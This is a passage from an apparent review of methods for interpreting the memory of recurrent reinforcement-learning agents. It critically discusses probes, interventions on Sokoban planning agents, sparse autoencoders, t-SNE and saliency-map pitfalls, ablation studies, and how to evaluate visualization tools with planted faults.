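Decoding such an agent's position would prove little, because the position is part of its input. Collisions are a better test. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and hardly moves. A linear probe of the hidden and cell states distinguished collisions from other moves with 98 percent accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 percent for random guessing, but that baseline is right only if half of the test steps are collisions. If one step in five were a collision, always answering "no" would score 80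 percent.

They then retrained the probe with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes most of the weights toward zero. Of the 3,072 elements, the ten with the largest weights were enough for 96 percent accuracy. A t-SNE plot of these ten showed four clear groups: collisions, forward moves without a collision, and two groups of turns. Expert 3 wanted DRLViz to sort the rows by how well they match a derived metric, and a probe of this kind does roughly that. It is also trained on all the rows together, so it can avoid picking ten copies of the same signal.

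Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the useful memory reaches by restarting the LSTM from zero at each step and feeding it only the last $k$ observations. The success rate kept rising until $k$ reached about 1,000 observations, over which an agent travels 89 meters on average. Restarting in the middle of a house is unusual for the network, which could explain some of the drop in success at small $k$. But agents trained from the beginning with a limit of 256 observations also did worse than agents without a limit, so older observations do seem to matter.

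In the most convincing experiment, which used no labels, Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent finish a journey, then copied its memory into a second blind agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent did much better than it did without the transplant, whether it travelled in the same direction or the opposite one. It usually skipped the detours that the first agent had made while working its way around obstacles. A stored list of turns would have reproduced those detours, so the memory must contain something more like a map.

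Wijmans and colleagues also decoded detailed maps of a house's free space from the agent's memory. A decoder trained on many houses can learn what a typical house looks like, so a map is evidence about the memory only to the extent that it is better than one decoded from an untrained agent.

These results don't settle whether the k-items agent has a map. The blind agents had their exact position at every step, whereas the k-items agent would have to infer its movements from the pictures before it could place anything on a map.

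### Decoding where an agent was and where it will be

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that does not receive its position. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its memory is a GRU with 512 units.

A position is a pair of numbers, so the decoder here fits numbers instead of choosing among classes. For each time offset, Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ that minimize

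$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (A h_i + b) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ gives the agent's displacement a certain number of steps earlier or later. The second term keeps the weights small, which stabilizes the fit when some elements stay inactive for whole episodes. The decoders beat a baseline built from the average displacement for offsets of up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions.

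Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the decoding of future positions as a sign of planning, but a decoder could partly predict those positions from the agent's present one even if the agent had no plan. The agent starts in the middle of the arena, so when it is 45 squares to the east, it has almost reached the edge. It must have come from the west, and a hundred steps later it will probably be farther west than it is now. Comparing the result with a decoder that receives the agent's true position and its last few moves would show how much more the hidden state contains.

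The data split is also a weak point. The decoder was trained on the first 75 percent of each episode and tested on the last 25 percent. Few test steps are therefore close in time to training steps, but both come from the same arena, and the agent tends to return to places it has visited.

The most important qualification concerns the agent's training. It had a second task besides earning reward, which was to predict its own position $p_t$ relative to the start:

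$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this extra task and trained agents on reward alone, linear decoders could recover the agents' positions no better than chance, even though knowing their positions would have helped the agents. These agents also did worse in large arenas. The k-items agent learned from reward alone too, which makes the experts' conclusion that it stores no positions more plausible.

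### A memory with the layout of the board

The fullest account of a recurrent agent's memory comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for tasks like this, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has no built-in planner, but it plays as if it planned ahead, and it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before its first move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.7 percent when the network receives the first picture ten times.

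The agent sees the whole board, so it does not need memory to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. If it plans, it can use its memory as a scratch pad. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out to read this memory in a DRC agent that plays on 8 by 8 boards.

The memory has three layers, each an LSTM that uses small filters, like those in an image network, instead of full matrices. Each layer's cell state holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The three layers together hold 6,144 numbers, 48 times as many as in the k-items agent. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

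The DRC agent's memory is nevertheless much easier to display than a GRU's vector of 128 elements, whose order is arbitrary. The order of the DRC agent's 32 channels is also arbitrary, but the squares within each channel follow the layout of the board. The network updates each square from that square and its neighbors, with the same weights everywhere. An analyst can therefore draw each channel as a small picture of the board and use a single probe for every square.

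### Drawing a plan and watching it change

Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. If a box starts two squares to the left of its target and the agent pushes it straight there, the push labels are "right" on the box's square, "right" on the next one and "never" on the target. The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could only assign them after the episode ended.

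The probe for a single square has just 160 weights, 32 for each value. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 episodes with different levels. Most squares are labeled "never", so the team scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each value and then averages the five scores. If 90 percent of the squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would have an accuracy of 0.90 but a macro F1 of only 0.19.

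The probes did far better than baseline probes that received the raw board instead of the cell state. This comparison is a little uneven, because a square's cell state can contain information from distant squares, while the baseline receives only one square or a block of nine. Comparing one-square probes with nine-square probes is more informative. Adding the eight neighboring squares improved the baseline a lot but hardly improved the cell-state probe, so the agent stores its information about a square in that square's cell state.

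To display a plan, Bush and colleagues draw an arrow on each square where the probe predicts a direction. The arrows mostly join up into paths from boxes to targets. Sometimes an arrow is missing, and we can't tell from the drawing whether the agent's plan has a gap or the probe made a mistake.

Redrawing the arrows after each tick or step shows how the plan changes over time. In Bush and colleagues' examples, paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent first plans a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target a box should go to.

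These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the change over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks, so the plan in memory became a better prediction of what the agent later did.

Among 50 versions of the agent from early in its training, those with more readable plans gained more from the extra thinking time. The correlation was strong, but it would also appear if both abilities simply improved with training.

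### Writing a different plan

The probe's weights also provide a way to change the plan. To make the agent represent value $k$ at some square, Bush and colleagues add the probe's weights for that value to the square's cell state $g$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's own score for $k$ then changes from $w_k \cdot g$ to

$$w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The test of the change is whether the agent goes on to act differently. A new arrow on the drawing straight after the change is not evidence that it worked, because the change is bound to raise the score.

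Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares of the short route at every step, and wrote the direction of the long route onto its first square until the agent had followed that direction. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in another 200 it concerned the path of a box. They made each set from 25 original levels by rotation and reflection. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

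| Route changed | Layer | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors, and the large spread means some sets did well. For the agent's route at layer 3, at least one random set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. There are only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one may send it down the long one. The last row therefore gives the clearest result. Random vectors almost never made the agent push the box the long way, while the probe's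 weights did so in four out of five levels.

The plans changed along with the behavior. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they wrote only the first square of the long route, but a few steps later the arrows form a complete path along it. The agent seems to have worked out the rest itself. This is much better evidence that the agent uses its plan than an accurate probe would be.

### Reading the plan without a probe

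Taufeeque and colleagues found that an analyst can read the plan directly from individual channels. They examined all 96 channels of another DRC agent, 32 in each layer, and sorted them by what they appeared to represent.

| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
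| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

If a "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Drawing the four directions in different colors shows the same kind of plan as the arrows, without training a probe.

Some channels show moves that will happen soon and others show later ones. This lets the agent hold two plans for one square, for example when one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down. The long-term channel for the second move is active well in advance, and the short-term channel takes over once the first box has passed. Bush and colleagues' arrows show only the next push from each square, so they would leave out the second plan.

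Sorting channels by eye has the same risks as finding flags by eye, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels. They erased what channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

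They then wrote to the channels to try to change the agent's next action. The table gives the success rate in a test on 10,000 moves. The interventions in the last two rows used probes.

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that feed the output | 99.7% (±0.2) |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% (±0.4) |
| Box path and agent path channels | 88.1% (±1.9) |
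| Box path channels | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% (±2.5) |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% (±0.7) |

The scores at the top are weak evidence about planning, because these channels sit just before the output and changing them is almost the same as choosing the action directly. The path channels are more informative, and for the agent's own path they did much better than the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes find a representation that is "predictive, not causal". Suppose that channel 5 controls a move and channel 9 tends to be active at the same time. Both help to predict the move, so the probe may give them equal weights. Writing with those weights then changes both channels equally, although only channel 5 affects the move.

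The gap is small for boxes (86.3 against 82.5 percent), so the probe must have found mostly the right channels. The scores for the agent's path are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves on which it was. This is probably why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's path so reliably with a probe, since the agent in their levels had to walk some way before it reached the boxes.

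Because each channel has a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could go on to study the weights that connect them. They found the following sequence:

1. The first layers of the network mark a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Filters extend each path by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They continue in a straight line more readily than they turn.
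3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a path that leads nowhere and so erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last point on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but they found the same kinds of filters in four others.

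This success depended heavily on a memory that keeps the layout of the board. Even if the k-items agent had a plan or a map, there would be no reason to expect it to be stored in a form that an analyst could lay over a picture of the maze.

### Finding features without naming them first

An analyst can train a probe only for a fact they have thought of. With a sparse autoencoder, they can look for recurring patterns first and name them later. Its wide layer, unlike the narrow one in the autoencoders of Koul and colleagues, converts each vector $h$ from the network into a longer list of numbers $z$, called features. The autoencoder then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Training keeps most of the features at zero at any one time, in the hope that each will represent one recognizable thing.

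In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on an agent that has to work out a hidden rule. The agent sorts nine colored shapes into four buckets and finds out after each move whether it was right. One of two rules applies for the whole episode.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
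| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so the agent can work out which rule applies from the game's response to its first move. The trained agent usually starts with rule 2 and switches if the game rejects its move.

The agent is a six-layer transformer, not a recurrent network. At every decision, its input includes up to eight earlier rounds. Tan and colleagues analyzed vectors of 256 numbers each, which the network computes afresh every time instead of carrying them forward. A sparse autoencoder needs only a collection of vectors, so an analyst could train one on the hidden states of a GRU, but this study can't show how well that would work.

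Their autoencoder minimizes

$$\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j z_j + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and no feature can be negative. The first term demands an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps the features sparse. The third asks a linear function $G$ to predict the agent's action scores $\ell$ from the features.

Some features are easy to describe. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This feature seems to mark a first guess under rule 2. Another is active when the agent puts a square into bucket 2, which is always right in these cases. Tan and colleagues based these descriptions on the 64 decisions at which each feature was most active, so a person still has to interpret a display.

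They also checked the features against eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent can choose. For each concept, they selected the features that correctly indicated it at least 80 percent of the time when active. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5 percent of the decisions involving a given shape, and in all of those involving a given bucket.

The perfect result for buckets is less impressive than it sounds, because when any of the selected features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3 percent of the time. This can happen even if every feature is reliable. Suppose three features are each active on ten decisions. All three are right on the same eight, but each is wrong on a different two. Each feature is then right 80 percent of the time, but the group is active on 14 decisions and right on only 8 of them, or 57 percent.

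The choice of concepts also made success likely. The bucket is part of the agent's action, and the third term of the formula trains the features to predict the action. The eight concepts did not include which rule applies, which is what the agent has to remember. A linear probe could test for this directly. The probe should do no better than chance before the first answer and be almost always right afterwards. Tan and colleagues also did not change any feature to see whether the agent's moves changed with it, so their study does not show that the agent uses these features to decide.

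## How can the displays mislead, and do they help experts?

Before training a probe, an analyst has to think of a fact the agent might remember, and often gets the idea from a display. A misleading display can lead the analyst to spend days testing for a fact the agent never stored, or to overlook one it did. Researchers have demonstrated some of these failures on artificial data and in games they could alter.

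### Groups and strands in a t-SNE plot

The three experts who tried DRLViz all rated its t-SNE plot the most useful view. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew, so they could see where its plots were misleading.

t-SNE drew two clusters at about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. It does this by design, because it adjusts how close points must be to count as neighbors according to how crowded each point's surroundings are. A stage of an episode in which the memory varies a lot can therefore fill the same area of the plot as one in which it hardly varies.

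Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot depend on the perplexity, which sets roughly how many neighbors the method considers for each point. Wattenberg and colleagues tested three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the values they tried showed the difference. Twenty k-items episodes can contain 10,500 points, so a perplexity that suits one episode may fail for all 20.

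Even the groups can be artificial. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, and a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clusters. They also plotted points along a knotted loop five times at this perplexity. Two runs gave a circle, and three showed breaks that the loop does not have. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave the same shape. An analyst should therefore repeat a plot with several settings and distrust groups that appear in only some of the plots.

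Repeating the plot doesn't show whether a strand is meaningful, because an episode can form a strand whatever the memory encodes. Suppose a GRU's update gate stays at 0.1 and every candidate value is random noise, unrelated to anything the agent sees. Each hidden state is then 90 percent of the previous one plus a little noise, and the correlation between states $k$ steps apart is $0.9^k$. The expected squared distance between them is $1 - 0.9^k$ times that between unrelated states.

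| Steps apart | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared distance between unrelated states | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

With 128 elements, the squared distances typically vary by only about 12 percent around these averages, so a state's nearest neighbors are nearly always the steps just before and after it. Because t-SNE keeps neighbors together, it draws a strand even though this memory contains only noise. A strand is therefore evidence of little more than a slowly changing memory.

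A group that mixes steps from many episodes is better evidence, because steps from different episodes aren't neighbors in time. The exception is the first few steps of each episode, which will gather in one place anyway because every episode starts with a hidden state of zeros.

The plot also depends on which trained network the researcher chooses, so showing only the best run can make a design look better than it usually is. Schlegel and colleagues trained networks in a ring of ten positions, only one of which gives a signal, so a network has to track how far it has moved. They compared two ways of feeding in the last action, adding it to the other inputs or multiplying it with them, and trained each design 50 times. The t-SNE plot partly separated the positions in the best run of the adding design, but not in the median run. The multiplying design separated them in both plotted runs.

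Schlegel and colleagues colored each plot twice, once by position and once by the last action. The second coloring showed that the adding design grouped its states strongly by action. An analyst who colors a plot by only one variable can easily miss another that explains the groups better.

### Testing what a saliency map suggests

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had drawn from saliency maps. Forty of the claims went beyond what the map highlighted and offered an explanation of the agent's behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

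Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind. They used ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. A saliency method blurs or masks part of the picture, which can produce images that never occur in the game. Changing the game produces a picture drawn by the game. If an agent has learned to recognize an object, that object should stay salient when it moves. The agents learned by A2C, as the k-items agent did, but they had no recurrent memory.

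In Breakout, the player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. The map was bright around such a tunnel, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the map became dimmer around the tunnel if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some places, but the map doesn't support the claim that it does so in general.

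The second claim concerned Amidar, in which the player travels along a network of passages and avoids enemies. The score printed on the screen was often as bright as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
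- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, while the score's brightness on the map stayed close to its usual pattern. Changes in reward and brightness were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). The agent evidently responded to the score, so the map had marked something relevant. But the map looked nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

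The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, based on their seeming brighter than distant ones. If so, brightness should be negatively correlated with distance. Atrey and colleagues measured this correlation in 1,000 frames of normal play and then moved the enemies.

| Enemy | Correlation in normal play | Correlation when the researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
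| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which fits the published p-value of 0.35. Atrey and colleagues conclude that brightness and distance are unrelated, but for enemy 4 the two were weakly related in normal play, and this is very unlikely to be chance. The relation almost disappeared when they moved the enemy, so something other than distance must have produced it, perhaps the part of the maze where the player and the enemy tended to meet. Someone watching the replay could not have told whether distance or something else was responsible.

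Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the scene would work less well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes. An analyst can partly avoid this by saving the hidden state and starting every altered version of the scene from the same copy. But the new picture may then not match what the agent remembers. If the soul-sphere jumps across the room, the agent might respond to the mismatch as well as to the new position. Moving the sphere at the start of the episode avoids the mismatch, but the agent may then take a different path.

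A researcher could test Expert 2's conclusion that the k-items agent deliberately ignored the soul-sphere until its turn came in the same way, by showing the agent the soul-sphere twice from the same distance and angle and changing only which items it has already collected.

### A fact that no single row shows

In the heat map, the main risk is overlooking a fact that the memory stores perfectly well. Suppose an agent has to remember whether it has the red armor, $a$, and whether it has seen the soul-sphere, $b$. Each number is 0.6 for yes and −0.6 for no. If the agent stores $a$ in one element and $b$ in another, the heat map shows two clear flags. A second agent might store the same pair of numbers rotated by an angle $\theta$:

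$$h_1 = a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta, \qquad h_2 = a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta$$

With an angle of 45 degrees, the two elements take these values.

| Has the red armor | Has seen the soul-sphere | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.85 |
| Yes | No | 0.85 | 0 |
| No | Yes | −0.85 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | −0.85 |

Both rows change when the agent picks up the red armor, but they change just as much when it first sees the soul-sphere. Either row can be gray whether or not the agent has the armor. An expert looking for a single row that records the armor would probably reject both, although $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ equals $a$. The layer that chooses the action also computes weighted sums, so it can read the rotated memory as easily as the original.

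In a larger memory, a fact can be almost invisible in the individual elements. If the hidden state varies equally in every direction and all 128 elements share the fact equally, each element's correlation with the fact is only $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. A weighted sum of the elements still recovers the fact exactly.

Principal component analysis doesn't solve this problem. In the example, both facts vary equally and independently, so no direction has more variance than any other. It could return the directions for the two facts, the two elements or any other rotation. A linear probe trained to predict the armor would find the direction that represents it.

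The gates of a GRU make some rotations less convenient. If $a$ has its own element, the network can close that element's update gate and keep $a$ fixed while $b$ changes. In the rotated memory, both elements have to change whenever $b$ does, so the network has to write $a$ back into them each time. This could be one reason GRU agents have flags, but training doesn't require flags.

Single rows reveal much more about some agents than others. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained LSTM agents to decide whether a noisy cloud of dots was moving left or right. In 72.9 percent of the LSTM's units, activity built up at a rate related to the strength and direction of the motion, so almost any handful of rows would have shown that the agent was accumulating evidence. This is an easy case, however,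 because the task requires the agent to remember little else.

By contrast, *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports that the hidden units of an LSTM navigation agent did not respond to particular locations the way place cells in an animal's brain do. An expert looking for a row that marks one corner of the maze would not have found a clear one.

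Even when a row does mark a place, a label that names only the place, such as "at the start", can be incomplete. In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020), 163 of 380 LSTM units were active at the start of a maze, but 59.5 percent of these, or about 97, responded there only when the reward was on a particular return arm. Those units combined the agent's place with information about the reward. An expert who happened to watch only episodes with the reward on the same side would have missed the reward's effect.

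### Are the readable elements the important ones?

An analyst who sorts the rows and studies the most striking ones hopes that these elements also matter to the agent. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a similar assumption in networks that classify images. For each unit, they measured how selectively it responded to one class:

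$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

Morcos and colleagues then erased each unit and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from erasing it was only 0.095. In a larger network for ten kinds of object, the correlation was −0.428, so erasing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a network for ImageNet, a large collection of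 images, selective units were no more important than the others.

They set the erased units to zero because replacing them with their averages did more damage. These image networks turn every negative value into zero, so zero was a common value for their units. We would expect the reverse for a memory element that stays at 0.9, where zero should do more damage than the average.

The study measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a serious loss in a few of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that erasing a unit selective for beds made the network much worse at recognizing bed-related classes. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, losing the ability to recognize one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Average reward could hide a similar loss if the agent needs a memory element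 only in rare situations, such as when it has passed the soul-sphere early.

Later work on image and language networks gave mixed results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that erasing one unit at a time could explain the conflict, since other units may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training instead of erasing units. They found that networks could do without selectivity, and that in some cases it impaired them.

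None of these networks was a recurrent agent, but two studies of agents address the same question. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) studied GRU-based agents that had to reach a given point. Some GRU units predicted which places in view were reachable, and others predicted how far the agent had come from its starting point. Erasing up to 50 of the reachability units had almost no effect, and the same was true of erasing random units. Erasing 50 of the distance units, however, brought the success rate close to zero.

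So units that predicted one fact were much more important than units that predicted another, and an analyst could not have known which from the predictions alone. The label of the important units was also incomplete, since the study attributes the drop to losing information about the distance to the target. Erasing just six target units was enough to cause a drastic drop. The reachability units may have been unimportant to the agent, or other units may have held the same information.

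*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) ranked the units of a simulated rodent's network by how strongly their activity changed during a behavior, much as DRLViz does when a user sorts by SIMILAR over an interval. Erasing 64 units in the network's final policy layer disrupted a spinning jump. Erasing units in its core layer that also changed with the behavior did not prevent the jump, although the rodent sometimes missed its target. A heat map of the core layer would have shown these units changing with every jump, and an expert could easily have concluded that they triggered it.

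### What have the evaluations measured?

The experts who tried these tools mostly liked them, but their approval doesn't show how often they reached correct conclusions. The table compares the evaluations.

| Tool | Participants | Material | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLViz | 3 experts, one of them a collaborator on the tool | 20 recordings of the k-items agent | Hypotheses about the memory, opinions of the tool |
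| DynamicsExplorer | The expert who developed the agent | 120 test runs of the ball in the maze | Failures found, comments |
| DRLIVE | Several deep learning experts | Recurrent agents on Atari games | A judgment that the system is effective |
| VISITOR | 8 experts | Three Atari games, no agent described as recurrent | Strategies found, comments |

Nobody knew what the k-items agent's memory contained, so the experts' hypotheses about it could not be scored. The VISITOR study came closest to measuring accuracy. In it, two of five experts noticed the rule about divers in Seaquest. With so few people, the true rate for experts of this kind could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Without a comparison group that only watched the games, we can't tell whether VISITOR helped the two who noticed the rule or distracted the three who didn't.

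Deshpande and Schneider (2020) describe another tool, *Vizarel*, which links an agent's observations, actions and rewards to a two-dimensional plot of its stored experiences. They present it as a prototype and report no user study.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, and treats visual analysis as one of four ways to explain a whole policy. The largest of the four groups, with 88 works, makes the policy itself interpretable or trains an interpretable copy. Saulières sorts methods by what they explain and how, and notes that the field has no agreed classification. These categories make comparable methods easier to find, but they don't show whether a method's explanations helped anyone.

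The tools' builders can reasonably answer doubts about accuracy by saying that the displays are meant to suggest hypotheses for later testing. Jaunet and colleagues present their display this way, and Strobelt and colleagues said much the same of their tool for text. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for the same exploratory purpose. On this view, a wrong hypothesis does little harm because a later experiment will expose it.

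But the experiments take time. Suppose that each hypothesis takes two hours to test. An expert with a memory display comes up with ten hypotheses, two of them right, which works out to ten hours of testing per correct hypothesis. An expert with only the videos comes up with three, one of them right, which works out to six. The display leads to more correct hypotheses, but each one takes more testing time. Whether real displays do better than this would have to be measured, and the builders' reply doesn't settle it.

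Schlegel and colleagues also argued in 2023 that existing tools came from language processing and were poorly suited to showing how an agent's memory relates to its surroundings and behavior. Deshpande and Schneider had made a similar complaint about tools for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers.

This was already out of date as a description of every available tool. Schlegel and colleagues cite work by Karpathy and colleagues and a 2017 system by Ming and colleagues, but by 2023 DRLViz, DynamicsExplorer and DRLIVE had all connected an agent's memory to its surroundings or actions.

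Their more specific objections still apply. An analyst of text can choose any passage as input, but an agent's recordings have to be coherent journeys and may leave many situations out. The right action at a given moment is also often unknown, whereas the correct next character is in the text. An analyst may see a memory element change without knowing whether the agent has just made a mistake.

### A study that could measure the benefit

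To score people's diagnoses, researchers need agents with faults that they have planted themselves. They could start with a k-items agent that works well and find a direction $v$ in its hidden state, scaled to length 1, that records whether it has the red armor. After confirming by intervention that the agent uses this information, they could erase it 50 steps after the agent collects the armor:

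$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The agent should then behave as if it had lost track of its progress. Other agents would get faults outside the memory. One might confuse the health pack with the soul-sphere because the researchers had altered its image layers, and another might fail to turn left because they had changed its action layer. A few agents would have no planted fault but would still sometimes fail. Participants would have to say whether an agent had a fault, where it was and which item or action it affected.

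If every memory fault involved a single element, a heat map would seem more useful than it is, so some faults should involve directions spread over many elements. The faulty agents should also fail in similar ways, so that participants can't identify the cause from the videos alone.

One condition would provide only videos of the episodes. A second would add the map, the action probabilities and the derived metrics, and a third would add the memory views. The second condition is necessary because a tool can help without its memory views. In DynamicsExplorer, for example, the ball's paths showed where the overshoots began. Only the difference between the second and third conditions would measure the benefit of seeing the memory.

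Suppose the memory views raise the share of correct diagnoses from 40 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement, the researchers need about 95 independent diagnoses per condition. Twenty-four participants could provide 96 per condition if each examined twelve agents, four in each of the three conditions. The condition in which an agent is shown would vary between participants. At 15 minutes per agent, this would take each person three hours.

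Diagnoses by the same person or of the same agent aren't fully independent. The analysis would have to account for both kinds of dependence, and a larger study would be safer. Participants would be hard to recruit, as Jaunet found with DRLViz. Graduate students who train such agents could take part after a tutorial.

Accuracy should be the main outcome, with time second. It's fairer to compare the share of cases each group has solved after 5, 10 and 15 minutes than to compare average times for correct diagnoses, because solving more hard cases raises a group's average. If people with videos solve only four easy cases, at 5 minutes each, their average is 5 minutes. If people with the memory views solve the same four just as quickly and four hard ones in 15 minutes each, their average is 10 minutes, although they solved twice as many cases.

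Testing people on agents without a planted fault would show how often the memory views lead them to see a memory problem that isn't there. Participants should also rate their confidence, because a display could do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

In some additional cases, the researchers could secretly swap the heat map for one from a different episode. If people did just as well with the wrong heat map, the contents of the correct one could not be what helped them.

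To test the builders' claim about hypotheses, participants would also write down every explanation they considered. After the session, researchers could check each explanation by intervention and compare the number of correct explanations per hour of inspection and testing.
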